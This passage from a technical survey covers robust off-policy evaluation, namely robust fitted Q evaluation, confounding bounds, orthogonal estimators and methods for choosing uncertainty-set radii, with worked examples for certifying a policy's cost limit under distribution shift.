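3. Regress $y$ on state and action to get a new $\hat Q$.
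4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Averaging $v$ over the starting states then gives the policy's estimated cost. This calculation doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities, because the next state depends on the current state and action but not on which policy chose the action.

### Stretching the upper tail

The robust version changes only the regression target. With a ratio set, the largest expected future cost is a mix of the mean of $v(s')$ and its CVaR over the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of next states. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, estimate such a mix with standard regression software, and Bennett and colleagues build on the same step. Both papers mainly describe lower bounds on reward. For an upper bound on cost, each round goes as follows:

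1. Compute $v(s')$ for each record from the previous round's $\hat Q$.
2. On half of the records, fit a conditional quantile $\hat\beta(s,a)$, the level that $v(s')$ exceeds with probability $1/(1+\Lambda)$. Quantile regression does this by penalising underestimates $\Lambda$ times as heavily as overestimates.
3. On the other half, compute the target
$$y = c + \gamma\big[\hat\beta + m\,(v(s') - \hat\beta)\big],$$
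where $m = \Lambda$ if $v(s') > \hat\beta$ and $m = 1/\Lambda$ otherwise.
4. Regress $y$ on state and action to get the new $\hat Q$.

The target multiplies any excess over the quantile by $\Lambda$ and divides any shortfall by $\Lambda$. For the part that wears out with probability 0.001 per step, with $\Lambda = 2$ and two steps left, the worst-case incident probability one step later is 3% if the part is worn and zero if it is sound. Nearly every sound part stays sound, so the quantile is zero. A record in which the part stayed sound gets a target of zero, and a record in which it wore out gets 6%. The average is 0.006%, the same as the recursion gave with known probabilities. The regression in effect doubles the rate of wear without estimating that rate separately.

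A simpler target would be $c + \gamma m\,v(s')$. It has the same average as the corrected target when the quantile is right, but it is much more sensitive to errors in the quantile. Suppose that, for some state and action, next-state costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and $\Lambda = 2$. The correct quantile and the worst-case mean are then both 6.7%. If the fitted quantile is 8%, the simpler target averages 5.2%, well below the worst-case mean, while the corrected target averages 6.8%.

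When $\hat\beta$ is close to the right quantile, its error changes the corrected average only in proportion to the square of the error. Statisticians call such a target *orthogonal*. CVaR is the minimum of the corresponding expression over all possible quantiles, so the error never lowers the average, which makes it safe for a cost limit.

The squared effect depends on next-state costs varying smoothly around the quantile. In the worn-part example, nearly all next states have the same cost, and the quantile equals that cost. A fitted quantile that is 0.1 percentage points too high then adds about 0.05 points at every step, or roughly 5 points over 100 steps, which is half the 10% limit. The bound stays valid but becomes much less useful. When next-state costs take only a few distinct values, Bennett and colleagues suggest the discrete form of CVaR.

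### When the records omit the reason for an action

Bruns-Smith and Zhou developed their method for logs in which unrecorded factors affected both the actions and the outcomes. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked well, and nobody recorded how they looked. The logged transitions after the drug are then better than they would be if everyone received it, so the true transition probabilities differ from those estimated from the logs even if nothing changes at deployment.

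The method assumes that the unrecorded factor is *memoryless*, meaning that, given the current recorded state, it doesn't depend on earlier states, actions or values of the factor. A lasting trait such as frailty would usually violate this. If the assumption holds, the recorded states form a Markov decision process without the unrecorded factor. An analyst can partly test the assumption by checking whether earlier states help predict the next state, given the current state and action.

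They also assume that knowing the factor changes the odds of the behaviour policy taking an action by at most a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction. If the policy takes the action with overall probability $p$ in that state, the true probability of any next state, divided by the logged one, lies between

$$p + \frac{1-p}{\Lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad p + \Lambda(1-p).$$

These two limits replace $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ as the values of $m$, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. If $p = 1$, both limits are 1, because doctors who always give the drug can't be selecting patients for it. With $\Lambda = 2$, the upper limit is 1.5 for an action taken half the time and 1.9 for one taken one time in ten. In the 100-step example with a logged incident probability of 0.0005 per step, these upper limits give worst-case episode rates of 7.2% and 9.1%, compared with 9.5% for the full ratio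 set.

A certificate of this kind allows for unrecorded factors but not for a changed environment. To cover both, the operator has to multiply the two ratios. If an unrecorded factor could raise the incident probability by a factor of 1.5 and deployment could then double it, the worst-case probability is 0.0015 per step. The episode rate is then 13.9%, so the policy fails.

A bound is *sharp* if some environment consistent with the logs and the assumptions reaches it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's bound is sharp with two actions but may be too high with more. Their counterexample has one state, $\Lambda = 3$, and three actions, which the behaviour policy takes with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. For all three actions to have their worst outcomes, each value of the hidden factor would have to give the first action a probability of 0.06 or 0.375, the second 0.14 or 0.60, and the third 0.25 or 0.75.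 No combination of these adds up to 1, so no behaviour policy could have produced all three worst cases together. The gap should matter only if the target policy randomises among actions in the same state, since the set is exact for any single state and action.

Bennett and colleagues avoid this difficulty by bounding the transition probabilities directly. Their bound is sharp for any number of actions, but only over the larger set of transition probabilities that they allow. An operator worried specifically about unrecorded factors can get a smaller bound by using the behaviour policy's probabilities, as in the 7.2% above.

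### How much the corrected target helps

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's simulations use *fitted Q iteration*, which also learns a policy by choosing the best action in each round, but they still show how much the correction helps. The simulated problem had four steps, two actions and 25 state features, with 5,000 records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou repeated the simulation 100 times and compared the estimated worst-case values with the exact ones.

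| $\Lambda$ | Mean squared error, simple target | Mean squared error, corrected target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5.25 | 10.87 | 0.56 |
| 8.5 | 50.72 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 432.9 | 2.69 |

With $\Lambda = 1$, where no correction is needed, the error was 0.29. At $\Lambda = 15$, the simple target led to the wrong action 8.2% of the time and the corrected target 0.004% of the time. In a harder version with 100 features and 600 records, the simple target led to the wrong action 48% of the time and the corrected target 30% of the time, but ordinary fitted Q iteration was already wrong 28% of the time.

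Even the corrected target becomes less accurate as $\Lambda$ grows. At $\Lambda = 15$, only the top sixteenth of next states lie above the quantile. The target multiplies these states' excess over the quantile by $0.5 + 15 \times 0.5 = 8$, because the behaviour policy took each action half the time. A few records therefore have a large influence on the fit.

The researchers also studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, with 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Leaving hospital scored +1 and death −1. Assuming no unrecorded factors, the policy that looked best had a clearly positive average value. At $\Lambda = 2$, its worst-case average was slightly negative, and about 1,600 starting states had estimates of −1 or less. When the researchers learned robust policies for $\Lambda = 3$ and above, many estimates were below −1. These must be fitting errors,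 because a patient's total score cannot be lower than −1. An analyst bounding cost can cap $v(s')$ at the highest possible cost in every round, which tightens the bound and keeps it valid.

### Correcting for visits in the worst-case environment

As in one-step problems, a flexible regression converges slowly, which would make an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive a large-sample normal distribution for linear models. Bennett and colleagues allow more flexible models by adding a correction similar to the one in a doubly robust estimate.

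The correction needs to know how often the target policy would visit each state in the worst-case environment. The fitted quantile already identifies that environment: it makes a logged transition $\Lambda$ times as likely if the next state's cost is above the quantile, and $1/\Lambda$ times as likely otherwise. Let the *visitation ratio* $w(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time the target policy spends in $(s,a)$ there, divided by the share of records with $(s,a)$ in the logs. For every function $f$ of state and action, it satisfies

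$$E_0[w(s,a)\,f(s,a)] = (1-\gamma)\,E[f(s_1,\pi)] + \gamma\,E_0[w(s,a)\,m\,f(s',\pi)],$$

where $s_1$ is a starting state and $f(s,\pi)$ averages $f$ over the target policy's actions. The equation balances time spent in a state against starts there and arrivals from elsewhere. To estimate $w$, the algorithm looks for a function that nearly satisfies the balance even for the $f$ that violates it most.

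The *orthogonal estimator* of worst-case cost is

$$\hat C = (1-\gamma)\,E[\hat v(s_1)] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(s_i,a_i)\big[y_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the corrected target computed from the final fits. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into an average cost per step, so the limit has to be on the same scale. The analyst again uses cross-fitting and adds 1.645 standard errors for an approximate 95% upper bound on the worst-case cost. Statisticians call an interval built this way, from an estimate and its standard error, a *Wald interval*.

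The theorem behind the interval requires the product of the errors in $\hat w$ and $\hat Q$ to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It also requires the largest errors in $\hat Q$ and $\hat\beta$ over all states to each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Unlike correct weights in ordinary doubly robust estimation, a perfect visitation ratio therefore can't make up for a poor $\hat Q$. This is because $\hat Q$ also determines which next states the adversary favours, so a wrong $\hat Q$ can lead to the wrong environment.

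The theorem also assumes independent records, but successive steps of one episode are not independent. Bennett and colleagues kept only every tenth step in their main experiment. An analyst who uses whole episodes should calculate the standard error from the variation between episodes.

### Errors that only loosen the bound

Some fitting errors remain however large the log is. Bennett and colleagues prove that the estimator still gives a valid bound in two such cases.

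If $\hat Q$ is correct, the bound remains valid even if the quantile and the visitation ratio are both wrong, provided the ratio is nonnegative. A wrong quantile can only raise the average target, so any error in the correction is upward. If the quantile is also correct, the bound is exact for any visitation ratio.

The function $\hat Q$ may also be wrong, as long as it exactly solves the Bellman equation formed with the wrong quantile. The correction then averages zero, and $\hat Q$ itself is too high. Such a solution doesn't always exist. If the quantile is fixed and far too low, each round can multiply differences in cost by up to $\gamma\Lambda$ (1.9 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\Lambda = 2$), and the estimates then grow without limit. Refitting the quantile every round prevents this if the quantile regression works well.

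The cost estimate can be dangerously low when the regression fits its targets badly. Suppose the worst-case environment spends 10% of its time in states where $\hat Q$ averages 0.3 below its target. Without a correction, the estimated cost per step is about 3 percentage points too low. Correcting with the right visitation ratio restores those 3 points, but a ratio half the right size restores only 1.5. Rare, high-cost states can easily cause both a poor fit and a wrong ratio, because the logs contain few records of them.

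### What the simulations of the orthogonal estimator found

The main test used a single state variable between 0 and 5, which drifted upwards unless the policy pushed it down at a small cost. Lower states gave higher rewards. The target policy intervened at 2 and above, while the behaviour policy usually did so from 1.5. Higher states were always worse, so the researchers could work out the worst-case environment exactly and simulate the true value. Each of ten replications used 20,000 logged transitions, half to fit the functions and half for the final estimate. The table gives mean squared errors for an average reward between 0 and 1.

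| $\Lambda$ | Fitted $Q$ alone | Visitation ratio alone | Orthogonal estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.0027 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.0139 | 0.0087 |
| 8 | 0.0062 | 0.0526 | 0.0057 |

The orthogonal estimator was the most accurate in every row, but its advantage over fitted $Q$ was much smaller when the estimate had to allow for a shift. It cut the squared error by a factor of almost 50 at $\Lambda = 1$, but by only 20% at $\Lambda = 2$ and 9% at $\Lambda = 8$. Its typical error rose from 0.002 at $\Lambda = 1$ to 0.057 at $\Lambda = 2$, which would be large relative to a cost limit of 10%.

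Most of that error is probably bias. At $\Lambda = 2$, the squared errors were 0.0032 with a spread of only 0.0006. If they came mainly from random sampling, some would be near zero and others several times the average. Bennett and colleagues report that the estimates were valid bounds throughout, so the bias was in the safe direction. But a Wald interval around a biased estimate doesn't have its stated coverage, and they don't report how often the intervals contained the true worst case.

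The researchers fitted the functions five times on each dataset and kept the 80th percentile of the five reward estimates, because poorly fitted runs tended to give values that were too low. The equivalent for costs, keeping one of the lowest of five upper bounds, would be risky in a certificate. It may improve accuracy when all five bounds are too high, but it generally favours a bound that is too low.

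A second test used a sepsis simulator with 46 state variables and 24 actions. Death scored 0, recovery 1 and continuing treatment 0.5. With no shift ($\Lambda = 1$), the policy's true average reward was about 0.532. The orthogonal estimate was also 0.532, fitted $Q$ gave 0.546 and the visitation ratio alone gave 0.386. The orthogonal estimate fell to 0.515 at $\Lambda = 2$ and 0.338 at $\Lambda = 4$. The estimate from the visitation ratio alone rose to 0.534 at $\Lambda = 2$, which is impossible for a true worst-case reward because allowing larger shifts can't improve the worst case. Computing the bound at several radii can therefore reveal a bad fit with little extra work, though passing this check doesn't prove that the fit is good.

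### Why logging the target policy itself is not enough

If the target policy produced the logs, ordinary evaluation only requires averaging the logged costs. Bennett and colleagues point out that robust evaluation can still be hard, because the policy may visit very different states in the worst-case environment.

Suppose an episode reaches a dangerous state only after five unlikely transitions in a row, and this happens in one logged episode in 10,000. With $\Lambda = 2$, the adversary can double the probability of each transition, so episodes reach the state 32 times as often. With $\Lambda = 4$, they reach it 1,024 times as often, or in about a tenth of episodes. A log of 100,000 episodes contains about ten visits to the state, and those visits determine the estimated cost in a tenth of the worst-case episodes, even though the behaviour and target policies are identical.

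The theorems handle this by assuming coverage. The orthogonal estimator requires a bounded visitation ratio in the worst-case environment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou require a bounded ratio for every policy because they also learn policies. These conditions guarantee only that the estimate converges as the number of records grows. A ratio of 1,024 satisfies them, but an estimate from ten relevant records would still be poor.

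Collecting more episodes of the same kind adds relevant records slowly. If the operator can safely start test runs in dangerous states, for example on a closed track, far fewer runs are enough. Fitted Q evaluation can use these records because it needs transitions from the relevant states and actions, but the logs don't have to include the policy's usual path to them.

### Total variation and the fail state

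A ratio set can't include transitions that never occur in the logged environment. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, use total variation sets, which can. Their algorithm learns a policy with the highest worst-case reward. For the cost of a fixed policy, the same dual formula gives the target

$$y = c + \gamma\big[\rho V_{\max} + (1-\rho)\,g(s,a) + (v(s') - g(s,a))_+\big],$$

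where $\rho$ is the radius, $V_{\max}$ is the highest future cost in any state, and $g$ is a function that the analyst fits to the logs. The best $g$ minimises the average of the terms that contain it. This turns out to be another quantile regression, at level $\rho$, so each round again consists of fitting a quantile and then a mean.

The new difficulty is finding $V_{\max}$. The analyst can search for the highest value when there are only a few states, but the search is impractical with a fitted function over a huge state space. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a *fail state*, such as a robot having fallen and being unable to get up, which gives no reward and which the system can never leave in any environment in the set. Rewards are never negative, so the fail state's value of zero is the lowest possible and no search is necessary. The counterpart for costs is a state that has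 the maximum cost forever.

An analyst who only wants a valid upper bound can drop this assumption by setting $V_{\max}$ to the highest possible cost. If no state has a cost that high, the bound will be too high but still valid.

The fail state also solves the coverage problem. In the worst case, the adversary moves probability from the lowest-cost next states to the fail state, whose value is already known. No other state becomes more likely than in the logs, so Panaganti and colleagues need the logs to cover only what policies would visit in the logged environment.

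The drawback is that the adversary can cause a failure from any state, even if the logs contain no similar failure. For a policy with no cost in the logged environment and a discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.001 raises the worst-case cost to 9% of the maximum, and a radius of 0.01 raises it to 50%. Under a ratio set, the same policy's worst-case cost is zero for every $\Lambda$. An operator who knows that some states can't lead directly to a failure should use a smaller radius for those states, or a set that excludes direct transitions from them to failure.

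Panaganti and colleagues tested their learned policies on simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a hopping robot. When they changed the forces or the stiffness of the robot's leg joint, the robust policies lost less reward than the non-robust ones. These tests don't measure how accurate the estimated worst-case values are.

The theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best robust one, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ records. The constants are so large that, with a discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.1, ideal coverage and six million pairs of candidate functions, the sampling term falls below the largest possible reward only at about $10^{15}$ records.

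### What the fitted functions must be able to represent

All three papers require some form of *completeness*, which means that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the chosen class must give another function in the class, at least approximately. Each round of fitting computes its targets from the previous fit, so if the class can't represent those targets, every round adds a new error. The procedure may then converge to a wrong answer or fail to converge.

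A larger function class isn't always safer, because the class must also contain the Bellman update of each added function. A class that works for ordinary fitted Q evaluation may fail for the robust version. In Bruns-Smith and Zhou's simulation, the ordinary $Q$ function was linear in the state, but the robust one was not, because the worst case depends on the spread of the next state, which varied. The linear models in the experiment could therefore only approximate the robust $Q$ function.

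The theory also needs a lot of data, because the version that Bennett and colleagues analyse uses a fresh batch of records for each round of regression. A discount factor of 0.99 requires about 690 rounds, so a log of 100,000 records provides about 145 per round, and only half of those are available for the quantile. Bruns-Smith and Zhou skipped data splitting in their experiments to save data, although their theoretical results assume it. An operator who does the same can check the result by simulating a process of similar size to the real one, with known transition probabilities, and counting how often the upper bound falls below the true worst-case cost.

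## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

A certificate for every environment within 0.013 nats of the logs is useful only if there is reason to think the deployment environment will be that close. That reason has to come from records of other environments, data on the new one, or someone's judgement, because logs from a single environment can't provide it.

### Differences between past environments

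An operator with data from several places or years can measure how much they differ and assume that the next environment will differ about as much. Blanchet and colleagues did this with a field experiment on 180,002 voters in 101 cities during Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The experimenters sent randomly chosen households one of four letters meant to raise turnout. The strongest letter warned that the neighbours would learn who had voted. A policy decides which letter, if any, each voter gets. Its reward is 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus a cost between 0.30 and 0.38 that depends on the letter.

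The researchers wanted to train a policy in some cities and use it in another. They estimated the radius in five steps:

1. Put a random 20% of the training cities in one group and the rest in another.
2. Group characteristics such as year of birth into bands, so that the KL divergence stays finite, and compute the divergence between the two groups' characteristics.
3. Fit a logistic regression of voting in each group, compute the divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and average it over the voters in the smaller group.
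4. Add the two divergences.
5. Repeat with 100 random splits.

About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2 nats.

That number is probably too small for a single city, because each estimate compares a pool of about 20 cities with a pool of about 80. KL divergence is convex, so a pool is never further from the other cities than its members are on average, and it is usually much closer. Suppose that 100 cities are the same size, and that 5% of cases are hard in half of them and 15% in the other half. Random pools of 20 and 80 cities then differ by about 0.001 nats on average, whereas a single city differs from the overall mix by 0.012 to 0.017 nats. An operator who plans to deploy in one city should therefore compare single cities with the rest.

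Sampling noise pushes the estimate the other way. Two samples from the same population never match exactly, and with $K$ categories of voters and samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$, chance differences add roughly

$$\frac{K}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

to the estimated divergence. With 36,000 and 144,000 voters, 1,000 categories add about 0.017 nats, as much as the real difference between cities in the example.

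Past distances can also give a probability that the deployment environment lies in the set. Suppose an operator has logs from one hospital and has measured the distance from it to 19 others. If the next hospital is as likely as any of them to be the furthest away, the chance that it lies beyond all 19 is one in 20. A radius equal to the largest past distance then covers the next hospital with 95% probability. With only four past distances, the probability is 80%, which is the highest that any of those distances can give.

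This argument requires the new site to resemble a random draw from the same collection. Blanchet and colleagues similarly say that the method works well if the new environment differs from the old ones in the way the old ones differ from each other. The Michigan cities all held the same election in the same month, so they provide evidence about another Michigan city but very little about the next election. A steady trend also breaks the argument. If the share of hard cases rises by three percentage points every year, next year's share will be further from the share in the oldest logs than any year's so far. If an operator picks the new site because it is unusual, such as a hospital with no specialists, the differences among ordinary hospitals don't reliably show how far it is from them.

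The researchers also tested policies trained with different radii, each time leaving out one city and estimating the policy's reward there. With a radius of 0.2, the 5th percentile of these rewards was −0.079 and the standard deviation was 0.090, compared with −0.110 and 0.099 for the ordinary policy. Some of this improvement may come from how they estimated the rewards. The experiment left ten voters in 18 without a letter and sent each letter to two in 18, so the importance weight is 1.8 for doing nothing and 9 for sending a letter. In a city of 500 voters, the standard error is then about 0.03 for a policy that does nothing and 0.06 for one that sends everybody the same letter. Training with a large radius favoured doing nothing, which would have made the estimates less noisy even if the true rewards varied just as much. The test also measured the rewards of trained policies, whereas a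 certificate depends on how often the worst-case bound at 0.2 nats would have held in the city left out.

In the small bandit, a joint uncertainty set with a radius of 0.2 nats has a worst-case incident rate of about 24%. At that radius, only policies with a logged incident rate below about 0.55% could meet the 10% limit.

### Using the contexts to predict the conditional shift

Many operators have no outcomes from other sites but can observe the new site's contexts. Reweighting corrects the estimate for the change in contexts but assumes nothing else has changed. Jin and colleagues propose using the size of the change in contexts as a guide to how much the outcomes given the contexts may also have changed.

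Their evidence comes from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments in psychology and related fields. Together the projects contain 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. The researchers took one site as the source and another as the target, used no data from the target except its covariates, and built an interval meant to contain the target site's estimated effect. They then checked whether the interval contained the estimate that the target site had obtained, and did this for all pairs of sites.

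Intervals that assumed no shift or corrected only for covariate shift contained the target estimate too rarely. Worst-case intervals had adequate coverage but were very wide, even though the researchers set the allowed shift from data that an operator wouldn't normally have. Intervals that used the size of the covariate shift as a limit on the conditional shift also had adequate coverage and were much narrower.

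The relationship appeared only after the researchers standardised both shifts. A simplified version for the small bandit measures each shift in standard deviations. The indicator for a hard case has a standard deviation of 0.30, so an increase from 10% to 13% hard cases is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. Within contexts, cost has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If its mean also shifts by at most 0.1 standard deviations, this adds at most 2.1 percentage points to the average cost. Reweighting alone gives 5.6%, so the upper limit is 7.7%. With 20% hard cases, the same rule gives $7.0 + 7.0 = 14\%$, and the policy fails.

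Jin and colleagues explain why the two shifts should be similar in size using a model in which many small, unrelated influences perturb the population at random. These influences favor no direction, so the averages of different quantities tend to move by similar numbers of standard deviations. Because the movements are random, an operator should allow for one larger than the typical size. If they follow a normal distribution, a one-sided 95% allowance is 1.645 times the typical size. With 13% hard cases, this raises the limit from 7.7% to 9.0%. The operator also needs many covariates to estimate the typical size, because a single covariate may by chance have barely moved even if the conditional shift is large.

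The model doesn't describe deliberate or concentrated changes. If a hospital replaces its monitoring equipment, the incident rate may double even though the patients stay the same. The observed covariate shift would be zero, so the rule would give a radius of zero.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these replication projects, where people at each site try to follow the same procedure and differ for incidental reasons. Their example of an unsuitable case is a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. In one of the two projects, the organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original finding to hold. Most of the results also concern treatment effects, which can stay the same when a policy's cost changes. The method is therefore more plausible for a second ward in the same hospital than for a new country, and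 it does not guarantee a limit on how bad deployment can be.

### A small sample from the deployment environment

Outcomes from the deployment environment are better evidence than any comparison with other places. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use such outcomes to correct an existing prediction model and then derive a radius for the error that remains. The model must predict a whole distribution of costs for each context, not only an average. The procedure works as follows:

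1. For each calibration record, compute the probability that the model gave to a cost no higher than the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate how they are actually distributed in each context. If 20% of costs lie above the level that the model expected only 5% of costs to exceed, the model gives too little weight to high costs.
3. Construct a map that moves each predicted cost to the level that would have had the right probability.
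4. Apply the map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the model's prediction.

The map moves the centre of the ball and also changes how the set measures distance. For costs between 0 and $D$, the radius is

$$\varepsilon = D\left[r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\,\right],$$

where $r_n$ is a high-confidence limit on the error in step 2 and $m$ is the number of costs the analyst simulates from the model. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set then contains the true distribution for the context in question.

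In the easiest case, the distribution in step 2 is the same in every context. With 1,000 calibration records, 10,000 simulated costs and 95% confidence, $r_n$ is then about 0.047 and the radius is 6.2% of the largest cost. With 100 records, the radius is 16%. If the distribution varies between contexts, each context has fewer relevant records and $r_n$ is larger.

The theorem assumes that the calibration records are independent draws from the environment where the decision will apply. The radius therefore covers only estimation error, not an unknown shift. This assumption is reasonable if the operator can run the target policy on a small scale at the new site. But the operator could then average the observed costs, and with 1,000 records Hoeffding's inequality gives that average a margin of 3.9% of the largest cost. For a limit on average cost, this direct method is simpler and tighter. The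 diagnostic method is more useful when someone must make a separate decision in each context, such as how many repair crews to have ready on a given day. The diagnostic method requires costs with a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply directly to an incident that either happens or doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with four kinds of error in the model: a wrong average, a wrong spread near one context, a heavy tail, and a rare group of very high outcomes. The average loss from imperfect decisions generally fell as the calibration sample grew. When only the average was wrong, refitting the model on the new data eventually did about as well as the method. The method's advantage was largest for the rare, very high outcomes.

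They then tested the method on records of power cuts from an electricity company in Indianapolis. The original model used data from 2014 to 2016, and from January 2017 the method made decisions month by month, using only earlier records. Over most of the period, its decisions were better and more stable than those of methods that kept the model fixed or refitted it regularly. In these experiments, though, the researchers tuned the radius to reach 90% coverage instead of using the one from the theorem. They tuned it on a separate sample in the artificial tests and on the previous 12 months in the power-cut study. Tuning on past months brings back the assumption that the next month will resemble them.

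An operator may have contexts from the new site but few or no costs. Mo, Qi and Liu proposed a method for learning treatment rules that uses such a sample, with or without costs, to choose the size of an uncertainty set centred on the logs. In *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, Li, Li and Luedtke (2020) suspected that the set might have to be very large when the shift is large. They offered this as a conjecture because a policy can sometimes do well in the new population even if the set doesn't include that population.

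Their example has three kinds of context, equally common in the logs. In deployment, 90% of cases are of the second kind and 5% are of each of the others. The smallest chi-square set that includes this population also includes one in which 90% of cases are of the first kind and one in which 90% are of the third. If the three kinds have average costs of 2%, 5% and 30%, the true deployment cost is 6.1%, but the worst-case cost over the set is 27.4%. The set includes populations in which the third kind is common, even though the sample has already shown that it is rare at the new site.

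They suggest centring the set on the sample instead, and making it just large enough to allow for sampling error. In the same example, with a chi-square radius of about 0.12 around the deployment population, the worst-case cost is 8.0%, and the policy passes a 10% limit. In their comment, they leave open how best to choose that smaller radius, though they mention a confidence set as one possibility. They still see a reason to centre the set on the logs when one policy will run at several sites and a sample is available from each. The radius can then be based on the site where the policy does worst.

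### An anticipated shift plus a margin for sampling error

If an operator expects a specific change, such as extending a programme to poorer districts, the radius can be the size of that change plus a margin for sampling error in the logs. Lambros and Melo (2026), in *Welfare at Risk*, test this in a simulation with eight markets, seeking a guarantee for the quarter of the population that does worst. The policy's average effect on welfare in each market is known, and only the markets' shares of the population can change.

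To create the shift, they moved half of the population of the two markets with the best effects to the two with the worst. The distance is 0.080 in their units, or 0.16 in the chi-square units used so far, because their definition includes a factor of one half. The ordinary estimate for the worst-off quarter was a welfare change of −0.091, but the true value after the shift was −0.206. With the original shares known exactly, a radius of 0.028 was enough to cover the true value. The guarantee formally requires a radius of 0.080, because a smaller set doesn't include the new population. The smaller radius worked because the actual shift wasn't the worst possible shift of its size.

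Lambros and Melo then estimated the original shares from samples of different sizes, simulating 300 samples of each size. Without a robust set, the bound almost never covered the true value. The table gives the radius at which the bound covered the true value in 95% of samples. It also gives the radius for sampling error alone, calculated from a formula in the paper, and the sum of that radius and the true shift.

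| Sample size | Radius with 95% coverage | Radius for sampling error alone | Sampling radius plus a shift of 0.080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 0.20 | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| 150 | about 0.09 | 0.047 | 0.127 |
| 600 | about 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

The sum of the two radii was large enough at every sample size, but this isn't guaranteed in general. A chi-square divergence behaves more like a squared distance, so a cautious analyst would add the square roots of the radii and square the result, which gives 0.15 for 600 records.

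The method's weakness is that it requires knowing the size of the shift, which the researchers knew here because they had created it. Suppose an operator had expected a shift of only 0.040. With 40 records, the total radius would be 0.216, which is still enough for 95% coverage because the large margin for sampling error makes up for the underestimate. With 600 records, the total radius would be 0.052, which is too small. An operator with more data therefore depends more on a correct guess about the shift.

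A single number also leaves out what the operator knows about the direction of the change. Suppose the operator of the small bandit expects the share of hard cases to rise from 10% to 30%, a KL distance of 0.154 nats. The worst-case incident rate over a joint set of that radius is about 21%, while the expected change itself gives a rate of 9%. An operator who can describe the expected change this precisely should compute the resulting incident rate directly and use the uncertainty set for other possible changes.

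Li and colleagues (2026) compare two robust methods and find that a worst-case set suits a decision maker who knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, because the known size can serve as the radius. If the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, an alternative called *robust satisficing* can give a better guarantee. Instead of choosing a radius, the analyst sets a base level of cost and finds how fast the cost can rise above it as the environment moves away from the logged one. In the small bandit, if only the mix of cases can change, the cost starts at 5% and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each additional percentage point of hard cases. Anyone who can estimate the share of hard cases at the new site can apply this rate to that estimate.

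### Radii that don't come from an estimated shift

Blanchet and colleagues suggest that a decision maker could instead set a limit on how much value to give up for protection against a shift. The decision maker computes the best worst-case value for a range of radii, then picks the largest radius at which that value is below the best value without a shift by no more than the limit. If the environment doesn't change, the actual loss is smaller than the limit, because a robust policy does better in the logged environment than in its worst case. In the Michigan data, policies trained with radii from 0 to 0.4 had nearly the same average reward without a shift.

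The budget makes sense for training a policy, where more robustness may reduce performance. But it measures how much the decision maker is willing to give up, which is unrelated to how much the environment will change. The robust calculation doesn't change the performance of a fixed policy, so the budget is just the increase in the cost bound that the operator will accept. If the small bandit's operator allows an increase of 3.4 points, the radius is 0.01 nats, whether the policy will be used in a neighboring hospital or on another continent.

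Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", which depends on attitudes to risk and beliefs about the new environment. In a certificate, the operator's attitude to risk belongs in the cost limit and the confidence level, and the radius should express only a belief about the environment. An operator who lowers the limit and also increases the radius out of caution counts the same caution twice.

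An expert can state such a belief only in familiar units, such as the share of hard cases, not in nats. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, define sets in more concrete terms, for data such as survey answers that may change with the wording of a question. Each change to a recorded answer has a weight, the set limits the total weight of the changes, and a hypothesis test guides the choice of that limit. When the shift was known, their robust trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% over ordinary ones, and they report similar improvements when the parameters were somewhat wrong. This is good evidence for the training method, but someone still has to specify which changes are likely.

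An operator who cannot justify a particular radius can report the break-even radius and compare it with familiar distances, such as those between two hospitals, between last year and this year, or between weekdays and weekends. The operator has to use the same measure and the same kind of set for every distance. If only the mix of cases can change, the small bandit's break-even share of hard cases is 35%. Suppose the shares at nine other sites range from 6% to 22%. The policy would then have met its limit at all nine, provided that the incident rates were the same there, and a reader can see how unusual the next site would have to be for the policy to exceed the limit.

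The safety factor, meaning the ratio of the break-even shift to the largest observed shift, depends on how the shift is measured. The break-even increase in the share of hard cases is 25 percentage points and the largest observed increase is 12, a ratio of about 2. In KL divergence, the same two environments are 0.227 and 0.062 nats from the logs, a ratio of nearly 4. The order of the sites is more reliable than the ratio, because both measures rank the sites in the same order as long as the share of hard cases at each is above 10%.

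### Tuning for average performance

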